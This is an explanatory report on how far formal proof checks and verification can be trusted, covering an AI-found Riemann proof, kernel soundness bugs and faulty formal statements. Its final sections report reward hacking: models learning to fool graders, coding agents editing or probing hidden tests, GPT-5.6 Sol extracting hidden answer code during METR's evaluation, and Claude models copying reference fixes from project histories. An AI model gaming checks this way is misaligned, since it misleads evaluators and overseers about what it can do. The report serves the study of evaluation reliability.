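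Some runs stopped before accepting or rejecting the proof. An older version of con-leche stopped because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Neither result counts against the proof, but someone had to recognize that the checks were unfinished and that the proof had not been rejected.

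The communities also list Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the exported proof. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the export was still unfinished on 22 November. Someone else may have completed a run sooner, and the official kernel had already accepted every file separately.

Sutherland published the exported files and instructions for his checks, so readers don't have to take his word for the results. If they did, his use of Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model found the proof, would be a serious weakness. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and enough processors can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes, whereas someone who doubts a referee's report has to referee the paper again.

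### What remains open about the Riemann proof

The communities certified only the original Riemann Hypothesis. The library also proves a version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Software matched all five main theorems to their formal statements, but anyone who relies on the four that the communities did not certify still has to judge whether their formal statements are right.

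On 29 November Axiom Math, an AI company, announced an extension of the proof to another family of zeta functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check found that the code compiled and used exactly the three extra axioms the company had declared. These axioms are supposed to be theorems from the literature, but somebody still has to compare them with the originals.

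Later checks of the original result have been favourable. On 26 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that he had finished checking the 76,000-line version, and Techno-Science reports that his tools found no errors. Root.cz mentions some technical and terminological objections, but no documented fault that would refute the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, later told the BBC that the prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The institute also has to decide who should receive a prize for a proof that owes so much to a machine, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*, and a proof assistant's kernel can't settle that question.

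### OpenAI's manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by one of its models. Xena estimates that around 45% came with some Lean code, though its count of 290 is closer to 40%. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Lean's kernel catches this sort of error, which a tired reader may miss.

The retractions are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. Three of the 432 papers without Lean code were retracted, or about 0.7%. If the 290 papers with Lean code had the same rate, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no retractions among them. A single mistake also seems to account for all three retractions.

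A paper can have Lean code without a kernel having checked its main result. For about 38 of the 290 papers, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The claimed proof of the conjecture still needs a referee or more Lean code. Buzzard says that for many of the papers nobody has yet answered all four of his questions, though he has no reason to expect the checks to fail.

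Even when the Lean theorem states the intended result, the written paper may contain a different proof. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If so, no kernel has checked the one in the paper.

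The formal statement can also be in dispute. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a precise mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

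*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the official problem explicitly excludes the kind of existence that OpenAI proved unless the solution also establishes further properties. On that reading, the Lean proof could be valid and still not solve that part of the problem. Running more checkers would not settle this, because the dispute is about what had to be proved.

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was short and already in Mathlib, so it was much easier to check than one for the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem. Xena describes a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A person would have to judge those lines before a proof of the statement could count as a proof of the conjecture.

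### Correctness and understanding

Some mathematicians object that a checked proof nobody understands is not yet mathematical knowledge. People read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and to find ideas they can use elsewhere, and a kernel's acceptance message provides neither. Alex Kontorovich said in an Associated Press report (republished by HeadTopics as *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*) that someone who has worked through a paper should have "a deep understanding of why something is true", and that he did not yet have that for the Riemann proof.

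Terence Tao has raised a broader version of this concern. In a lecture at Caltech in October 2026, he argued that solving problems is only a means to the wider ends of mathematics. He said that pursuing solutions blindly was now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express. On his view, a field could produce correct theorems faster than ever and still be in poor health.

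The usual reply is that understanding and correctness are separate questions. Kontorovich himself accepts this in part. He called the computer "way pickier than I am" and thought a proof that passed its check would very probably satisfy him too. A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof of the hypothesis removes that condition, even if nobody understands why the hypothesis is true.

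People can also believe they understand a wrong proof, as readers of Kempe's proof and Voevodsky's false lemma did. A reader's sense of understanding a proof is therefore weaker evidence that it is correct than acceptance by a proof assistant's kernel, at least once experts have agreed on the formal statement.

The reply is convincing about correctness, but it doesn't address Tao's concern, which is about what mathematics is for. The two questions are also not completely separate, because people need to understand the subject, if not the proof, to judge the formal statement, as the dispute over Yang–Mills theory shows.

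A formal check can make a proof easier to understand. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive discussion that includes Buzzard's account of Scholze's proof, one contributor described another proof, part of which consisted of fiddly inequalities. Knowing that software had verified them was reassuring and let readers concentrate on the more interesting geometric ideas.

Mathematicians are now trying to explain the Riemann proof. Alpöge's announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he later said the figure was a joke. Rubinstein has published a draft that sets out the argument in 15 steps and connects the distribution of prime numbers with elliptic curves, which come from a different part of number theory. His version of 22 November has 265 pages and is still incomplete. Two longer accounts have 1,155 and 1,687 pages.

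AI did much of the work on the two longer accounts, and Root.cz reports that no full independent human review has taken place. They are ordinary prose, so they need to be read as carefully as any other mathematical paper. A mistake in one of them would be a fault in the explanation and would not invalidate the Lean proof or the theorem.

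## What can still be wrong when a formal check succeeds?

A proof assistant can accept a proof of a statement that differs from what its authors meant, or a bug in the checker can make it accept an invalid proof. Verified software also depends on compilers, operating systems and hardware that may not behave as the proof assumes. In the published counts, faulty statements are by far the most common of these problems. Known checker bugs have mattered mainly for proofs built to exploit them.

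### Specifications that ask for too little

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that it return an ordered list, a function that always returns the empty list is provably correct. Adding one or two requirements may not fix this. The table shows what happens to the list 3, 1, 3 under increasingly strong specifications.

| The output must be | A wrong function that qualifies | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
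|---|---|---|
| In order | Returns the empty list | (empty) |
| In order and as long as the input | Returns a row of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, using only numbers from the input | Repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| The same, using every number from the input at least once | Adds copies of the smallest number in place of other repeats | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order and a permutation of the input | None | – |

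A proof assistant would accept a proof that each of the four wrong functions meets its specification for every list. Yet all four would fail a single test with input 3, 1, 3 and expected result 1, 3, 3. It is therefore worth trying a specification on a few examples even when a proof will follow.

A specification that requires too little is harder to notice than one that requires too much, because it makes the proof easier and a successful proof doesn't reveal the problem. If the specification requires too much, nobody can prove that the program meets it. A successful proof also doesn't reveal that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions.

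### How often do formal statements miss the meaning?

The most detailed count of discrepancies between problems and their formal statements is for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from competitions and textbooks, each written in both English and a formal language. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions by hand and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 of the Lean statements.

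Sixteen of the original statements were impossible to prove because of slips such as a missing bracket or the wrong library function. Another 169 were easier than the English problem, and the researchers called 81 of those excessively simplified. The easier statements usually left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the problem concerned all real numbers.

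Researchers had been using the benchmark since 2021, but people were still finding errors and unprovable theorems in it in April 2025, according to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025). Unprovable statements cause persistent failures that someone may investigate, whereas excessively simplified ones raised scores. Of 36 such simplified problems in one half of the benchmark, the model Goedel-V2 proved 31 in their original form but only 19 after correction. So for at least 12 of them, Lean had accepted a proof of an easier version of a problem the model could not solve.

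Language models also make mistakes when they translate problems into Lean. Ospanov and colleagues tested two specialized translators, Herald and Kimina, and had Lean experts judge whether each translation was faithful. They compared the experts' verdicts with those of an automated judge, which translated the Lean back into English and used a language model to compare the result with the original problem. The table gives the results for the original test half of miniF2F.

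| Translator | Attempts allowed | Faithful, according to the model judge | Faithful, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the judge was too strict and must have rejected at least a third of the Kimina translations that the experts accepted. With 128 attempts, it approved nearly everything, although the experts found more than a third of Herald's translations unfaithful.

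The two verdicts in the lower rows don't always concern the same translation, because the experts read only the first attempt that compiled. Some later attempts may have been better, but a judge that sees many attempts also has many chances to make a mistake. If it had a 3% chance of accepting each unfaithful translation, independently of the others, it would have about a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128.

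Ospanov and colleagues then measured how much a wrong statement affects the final result. They started from the English problems, kept only translations that experts considered faithful, and had models try to prove them. With Kimina as the translator and Goedel-V2 as the prover, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. When the researchers gave no credit for oversimplified versions of the competition problems, the figure fell to 49.2%, so more than a third of the accepted proofs did not solve the original problem.

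After the researchers corrected the benchmark, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so only about 6% of the accepted proofs failed in this way. Since experts had already removed unfaithful translations, much of the original gap probably came from errors in the English statements that people had put in the benchmark. A model can translate a flawed problem perfectly and still prove the wrong theorem.

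These translators date from 2025, and current models may do better. Competition problems mostly use definitions already in Lean's library, so their statements are easier to check than those of research papers. A related problem is that in about 13% of OpenAI's 2026 papers with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem.

People found most of these errors by comparing the formal statement with the original, which requires knowledge of both the mathematics and the formal language. Ospanov and colleagues also supplied a formal proof of every corrected statement. These proofs rule out unprovable statements, but experts still have to judge whether each statement matches the original.

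### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating the procedure from 3 gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with help from AI, that appeared to refute it. The code had no gaps marked "sorry". Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

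The proof relied on a bug in the kernel, so it showed nothing about the conjecture. The bug made it possible to prove False, a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so someone could just as easily have used the same bug to "prove" that the conjecture is true.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the kernel dropped some arguments without checking them when it processed a complicated kind of type definition. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code does check those arguments, so the bug affected only definitions that reached the kernel by another route. The postmortem describes the bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logical theory.

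Nanoda did not have this bug, but the version that accepted the proof had an unrelated one. Someone had reported that bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before the Lean bug was reported. Both checkers accepted the proof because the part that Lean's kernel failed to inspect was something the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

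On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of False and reported it. A proof of False is clearly an error in the checker, so there was no need to argue about number theory. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. They released version 4.32.2 the same day, and in the release notes (Lean, 2026) they advised people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

Other proof assistants have had bugs of this kind. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found them in Isabelle, which is also well established. In a March 2026 trial, a researcher using a language model found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The researcher cautioned that the hints for the two systems had been unequal, so the result does not show that Lean was safer. Lean's record that summer is another reason not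 to read much into a search that found nothing.

### Eight fixes in a month

From 22 July to 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight bugs that could have led Lean to accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found the earliest of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1, exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already get a false proof accepted in cruder ways.

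Three of the eight, including Hulin's, did not affect people who used Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for proofs from an untrusted source. Comparator checks an exported copy of the proof. The table describes the other five and how nanoda handled them. It draws on the notes for the 28 July, 10 August and 21 August releases.

| Fixed | Fault in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
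| 28 July | The kernel skipped some arguments in a type definition | An older version did, because of another bug |
| 10 August | The kernel failed to recognize some types as statements | No |
| 21 August | The kernel wrongly treated a malformed expression as ordinary data | Yes |
| 21 August | Stored answers to earlier comparisons could change later answers | No |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted the computer's memory | No |

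Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three faults in the lower rows, using the company's internal models. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, all three need deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who receives a proof from a stranger, but not to someone writing and checking ordinary Lean code.

The kernel bugs imply little about existing mathematics, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to produce the exact malformed definition that a kernel fails to check. But they do weaken the argument that a kernel is reliable because it is small and many people have used it for years without trouble. Ordinary use rarely tests the unusual inputs that would expose such bugs, and people found several soon after they began searching with strong models.

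The developers also added checks to limit the damage from bugs they don't know about. For example, when someone defines a new type, the kernel generates rules for reasoning about it. It now checks these rules, which it used to accept automatically.

### Several checkers, exported proofs and verified checkers

Running a second, independent checker is the simplest protection, and it works well against honest mistakes. But someone who wants to deceive the checkers can look for one bug in each and combine them. The Collatz proof relied on such a combination of bugs, whether or not anyone planned it.

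Checkers may also share bugs. Lean4lean, another external checker, had the Collatz bug because its developers copied this part of its design from Lean's own kernel. Nanoda is a separate implementation, but it accepted the proof based on the malformed expression, which lean4lean probably would have rejected. Another checker therefore helps most when different people wrote it with a different design and users keep it up to date.

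Lean lets authors write programs that change how it reads and displays code, so a theorem on the screen may differ from the one the kernel accepted. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, proposed an official tool that would address this by checking the exported proof instead of the displayed code. One person would write the formal statement, and the tool would confirm that someone else's exported proof proves it and uses only permitted axioms. Volunteers had already built two prototypes, and Comparator now performs this kind of check.

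Rute stressed that such a tool is useful only if the reference statement is correct, and suggested that the statement's author write it independently of the proof and test it extensively. In the same discussion, Bailey objected that rechecking everything a proof depends on can take a lot of time and computing power. He thought such rechecking was reasonable for a high-profile result, but unsuitable for an automatic grader or for training an AI model.

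A later case shows why the list of axioms matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a few lines of code that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a successful proof. The code exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text-handling function and the compiled program that runs it. For one extreme input, the definition gave empty text, but the program returned the original text.

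The fault here was outside the kernel. The code used an optional command that tells Lean to trust its compiler, which Lean records as an extra axiom. Anyone who listed the axioms would have seen the extra one, and a checker that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the more dangerous part of the fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

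The most ambitious response is to prove that the checker itself is correct. Con-leche, one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a proof of its own correctness. Such a proof can rule out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz case, as long as it covers the whole checker. The guarantee still depends on an accurate description of the logic's rules, and on the correctness of the software that checked the proof, the compiler that built the checker, and the computer that runs it.

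Verification also cannot remove every assumption about the logic. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians worry about the consistency of Lean's rules, which resemble foundations they already accept. A mistake in the program is a more realistic worry, and verification can greatly reduce that risk.

### Bugs in verified software

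A proof about software has to describe the environment in which the program runs. In a distributed system, that environment includes several computers that cooperate to provide one service, such as storing data. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, read and tested the code of three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers.

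The researchers found faults in the specifications, in the tools, and in the layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. They found no bugs in the distributed protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate their work, according to a passage from the study quoted in Faria's (2017) mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They had spent more than eight months on the work and had looked specifically for protocol bugs.

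In MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, one example of what a specification may get wrong is whether a service guarantees to carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer asks a bank's server to transfer £10, the reply gets lost, and the customer's computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't cover repeated requests, a server that transfers £20 may still satisfy it, so a valid proof may not rule out this error.

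Verification did remove faults from the part it covered, and tests of compilers are even better evidence of this. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, so a bug in it can break a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs and looked for errors in how different compilers translated them. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code when given valid programs.

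CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved much of it correct. According to a paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the middle-stage bugs that researchers found in all the other compilers were absent from CompCert. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, despite using about six years of processor time to search.

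The comparison is close to fair because the researchers tested verified and unverified compilers with the same method. Despite ordinary programming practices, including review and testing, the unverified compilers had faults that CompCert lacked. The result doesn't show that CompCert is free of errors, since random programs may never trigger some of them. The compilers also differed in ways other than verification, such as how much they optimized the code.

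### Newer cases in cryptography and operating systems

Cryptographic software is a natural use for verification because a small arithmetic mistake can destroy its security. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the record of HACL*, a library that Bhargavan helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code that connects the library to particular kinds of computer. This code has about 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 generated from verified code.

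Bhargavan also works on libcrux, a newer library from the company Cryspen. In February 2026 he acknowledged recent bugs in its unverified parts, but wrote that nobody had found any in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputed this. The two companies were already arguing angrily, and each had a reputation to defend.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026), of Symbolic Software, reports 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries that verification had not prevented. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a mismatch in the order in which computers store bytes, caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation and a false proof about how the software encodes data.

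The four errors in specifications and proofs weaken the case for verification more than errors in unverified code do, because a wrong specification undermines what the proof claims. Unverified code is outside that claim, although users may not realize how much code is left out. Bhargavan's post did not respond to all of these findings, because Kobeissi released his latest revision months later, in June. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though he says the two projects differed in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered.

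Another gap can arise when the proof is about a translation of the program. Cryspen's developers write code in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into F*, a language in which they can prove properties of the code. Kobeissi (2026) examined the tool's 35 stages in *Verification Facade* and identified ways the translation can differ from the original. If it does, a valid proof about the F* version may not hold for the Rust program that people run.

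One way to narrow this gap is to verify the instructions the processor receives. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to do this for xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. (An operating system's kernel is its central program, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) The proof takes about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code.

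The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, or about 1.7 per thousand lines, including some that could crash it. xv6 was written for students to read and wasn't designed for verification. Because the proof covers the compiled instructions, its users don't have to trust the C compiler, but they do have to trust Rocq and a mathematical model of the processor and its surrounding hardware. The researchers also found a bug in the processor model, which shows that even a proof about compiled instructions can start from a wrong description of the machine.

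### How do these failures compare with referees' mistakes?

No study described here had referees and a proof assistant judge the same set of research proofs, so the comparison is indirect. The evidence strongly favours proof assistants for checking whether the reasoning is valid. Kempe's faulty proof stood for 11 years, and Voevodsky's false lemma went undetected through years of seminars. The false proofs in the Lean cases were demonstrations of bugs, and the best-known lasted three days before someone reported the fault.

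The record of known errors is probably less complete for referees than for proof assistants, because errors in little-read papers may never be found. But the recent burst of Lean fixes shows that the public list of kernel bugs was also far from complete in June 2026, and nobody knows how many bugs remain.

Kernel bugs are also easier to recover from than a referee's carelessness. After a fix, anyone can run the new kernel on every existing proof, and a proof that depended on the bug will fail.

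The comparison is less favourable for statements. More than half of miniF2F's problems had a discrepancy, while the judges in the Open Proof Corpus erred on perhaps 5% of competition proofs. These figures measure different things, because many of the discrepancies were simplifications that left a true and provable theorem, and people introduced them while building the benchmark, before any proof existed. Mathlib's definitions have had much more use and review than miniF2F's statements, so its error rate is probably far lower. To measure it, experts would have to compare a random sample of formal theorems with the mathematics each is supposed to express.

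The work on distributed systems and on xv6 shows that human checking and formal proof have each revealed software bugs that the other missed. Neither study's bug count is an error rate, because the total number of bugs is unknown and the searches involved different amounts of effort.

A better comparison would need verified and unverified programs that do the same job, with equal effort spent looking for faults in each. It would have to count faults in the specification and the connecting code as well as in the verified part, since a fault in any of them can crash a user's server. For mathematics, researchers could plant errors in both proofs and formal statements, then measure how many of the errors referees and formal checks each catch. Both groups would need human readers for the formal statements, because a kernel can't check whether a statement expresses the intended theorem.

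## What happens when a system is trained or selected to pass the check?

Ordinary Lean proofs almost never trigger a kernel bug, but the false Collatz proof got past two checkers because it did. A check's error rate depends on the work it receives, so the rate measured on ordinary work may be far lower than the rate on output from a system optimized to pass.

Developers optimize against a check in two ways. In repeated sampling, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer keeps one that passes. Each wrong attempt at a given task is no more likely to pass, because the model doesn't change, but more attempts make it more likely that at least one wrong answer passes. Training does change the model. If the check accepts one kind of wrong answer, training can make that kind more common, and the false acceptance rate then rises even though the check is the same.

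Suppose a checker wrongly accepts any answer that contains a certain word and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of a model's wrong answers contain the word, the false acceptance rate is 1%. If training leads the model to put the word in every answer, the rate becomes 100%.

### Trying until something passes

In the notation used earlier, a check accepts an attempt with probability *s* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. Suppose a model makes up to *N* independent attempts at a task and submits the first one that passes. According to a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives, the chance that it submits a right answer is:

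(*p*(1 − *b*) / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The success rate is the share of accepted work that is right, multiplied by the chance that at least one of *N* attempts passes. As *N* grows, that chance approaches 1, but the share stays the same, so extra attempts can never raise the success rate above that share.

Across a set of tasks, allowing more attempts also tends to lower the share of accepted work that is correct, because the easy tasks pass early and later attempts go to the hard ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of its attempts right on 50 easy tasks and 1% right on 50 hard ones. The check accepts every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones.

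| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a right answer accepted | Tasks with a wrong answer accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 2.7 | 6% |
| 10 | 53.6 | 19.3 | 27% |
| 100 | 58.1 | 41.8 | 42% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds fewer than five right answers and about 22 wrong ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of programming exercises. They used the original tests as the check and a larger set of tests as the reference. Solutions that passed the check were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. In many cases, even unlimited attempts could not bring a weaker model up to the accuracy that GPT-4o achieved with one attempt. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number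 of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

Iyengar repeated part of this work in 2026 with published results from 17 models on HumanEval. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, the lowest rate, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues because a stronger model produces far fewer wrong programs. At Vicuna-7B's rate, a model that is right 10% of the time would have about 12% of its accepted programs wrong. At GPT-4o's rate, a model that is right 90% of the time would have only about 3% wrong.

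Asking more model graders may not help, because they often make the same mistakes. In one collection of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six of eight graders. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of just one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, where the graders shared fewer errors, the same change improved the final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

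Selection doesn't always favour work that exploits the check. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method in which a second model chooses among a coding agent's possible next actions. Attempts to pass without solving the task, such as editing the tests, were rare with or without the method, and no version of it changed their rate significantly. But the second model chose actions by their apparent progress, not by whether they passed the final tests, so this was weaker pressure than keeping whatever passes.

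### Learning what the check accepts

Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score without doing the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the checks used for training. It concludes that the damage depends more on whether the model can learn to cause an error than on how often the error occurs at first.

Random errors in the rewards mostly slow learning. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% without the errors. But another model's performance collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

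Systematic errors in a checker can do much more harm than random ones. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. In the same study, the model didn't learn a trick that the checker accepted only half the time.

A model grader can have such a fault without anyone planting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a grader that could be fooled by the opening phrases of an argument. By the end of training, 94.26% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the grader accepted empty answers.

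A grader's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how reliable it will be once a model is trained against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based answer matching with model graders on mathematics problems. The model graders were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training, so rewards rose without a matching improvement in the answers.

Weak tests don't always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on MBPP exercises, using the original tests in some runs and stronger tests in others. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but Zhang found no matching effect on exercises kept out of training. Gupta and Joshi report that wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters,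 so it may have been too weak to discover what the tests missed. The gaps in the tests may also have differed too much between exercises for one trick to work on many of them.

### Coding agents and METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Coding agents have more ways to exploit a check because they can often read files and run commands on the computer where the tests run. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that all three commercial coding agents it evaluated sometimes gamed the tests, even on clearly stated problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer ones did so less often, though the study could not rule out that the behaviour had only moved to harder problems.

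*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate ranged from 16.3% on one kind of task to 82.5% on another. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, these figures don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. They also don't show how much of the behaviour came from training against tests.

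*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then gave them new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so only a model that gamed the tests could pass. Earlier training meant to give the models good character did not prevent reward hacking.

Cheating can make a benchmark result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

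| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although every row describes the same model and attempts. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but said it considered none of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder adds that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the suite provides little evidence about horizons of 71 or 270 hours.

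METR credits the findings to "our detection" and does not say whether people or software identified the cheating. The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, depends on that detection as well as on the tests. Any cheating that METR missed would make the estimate too high. The model might also have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated if it had attempted them honestly, which would make the estimate too low.

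METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. METR therefore needed evidence from outside its own tests to decide which of its estimates was plausible.

### Solutions copied from project histories

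The computer environment for each SWE-bench Pro task originally contained the project's full history, including the developers' solution, which an agent could find and submit as its own.

In an audit reported by VentureBeat, Datacurve found this kind of cheating in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed from Claude Opus 4.6 and from Claude Opus 4.7. Most other models ignored the history. Datacurve produces a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in showing the weakness of SWE-bench Pro.

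Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports a much higher figure for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, which retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. Jain's team at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, measured this with a software agent they built to read records of attempts. The figure is not directly comparable with Datacurve's because it covers only successes and includes fixes found on the public web. The model might have solved some of those tasks without help, but its score fell sharply when the team sealed the project histories and restricted internet access.

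Poolside, a company that develops coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one model's SWE-bench Pro score rose 20% over a weekend during training, to about 64%. The developers became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. They found that the model had been searching project histories for the reference solutions.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions, and replaced it with DeepSWE. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The change in ranking may also reflect other differences between the two benchmarks.

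If the developers' solution is correct, so is an exact copy of it, so the copied code's passing result may have been correct. A human reviewer who saw only the patch would also have had good reason to accept it. The mistake is to treat the pass as evidence that the model can solve the problem. To catch that mistake, a person or program has to examine how the model produced the patch.

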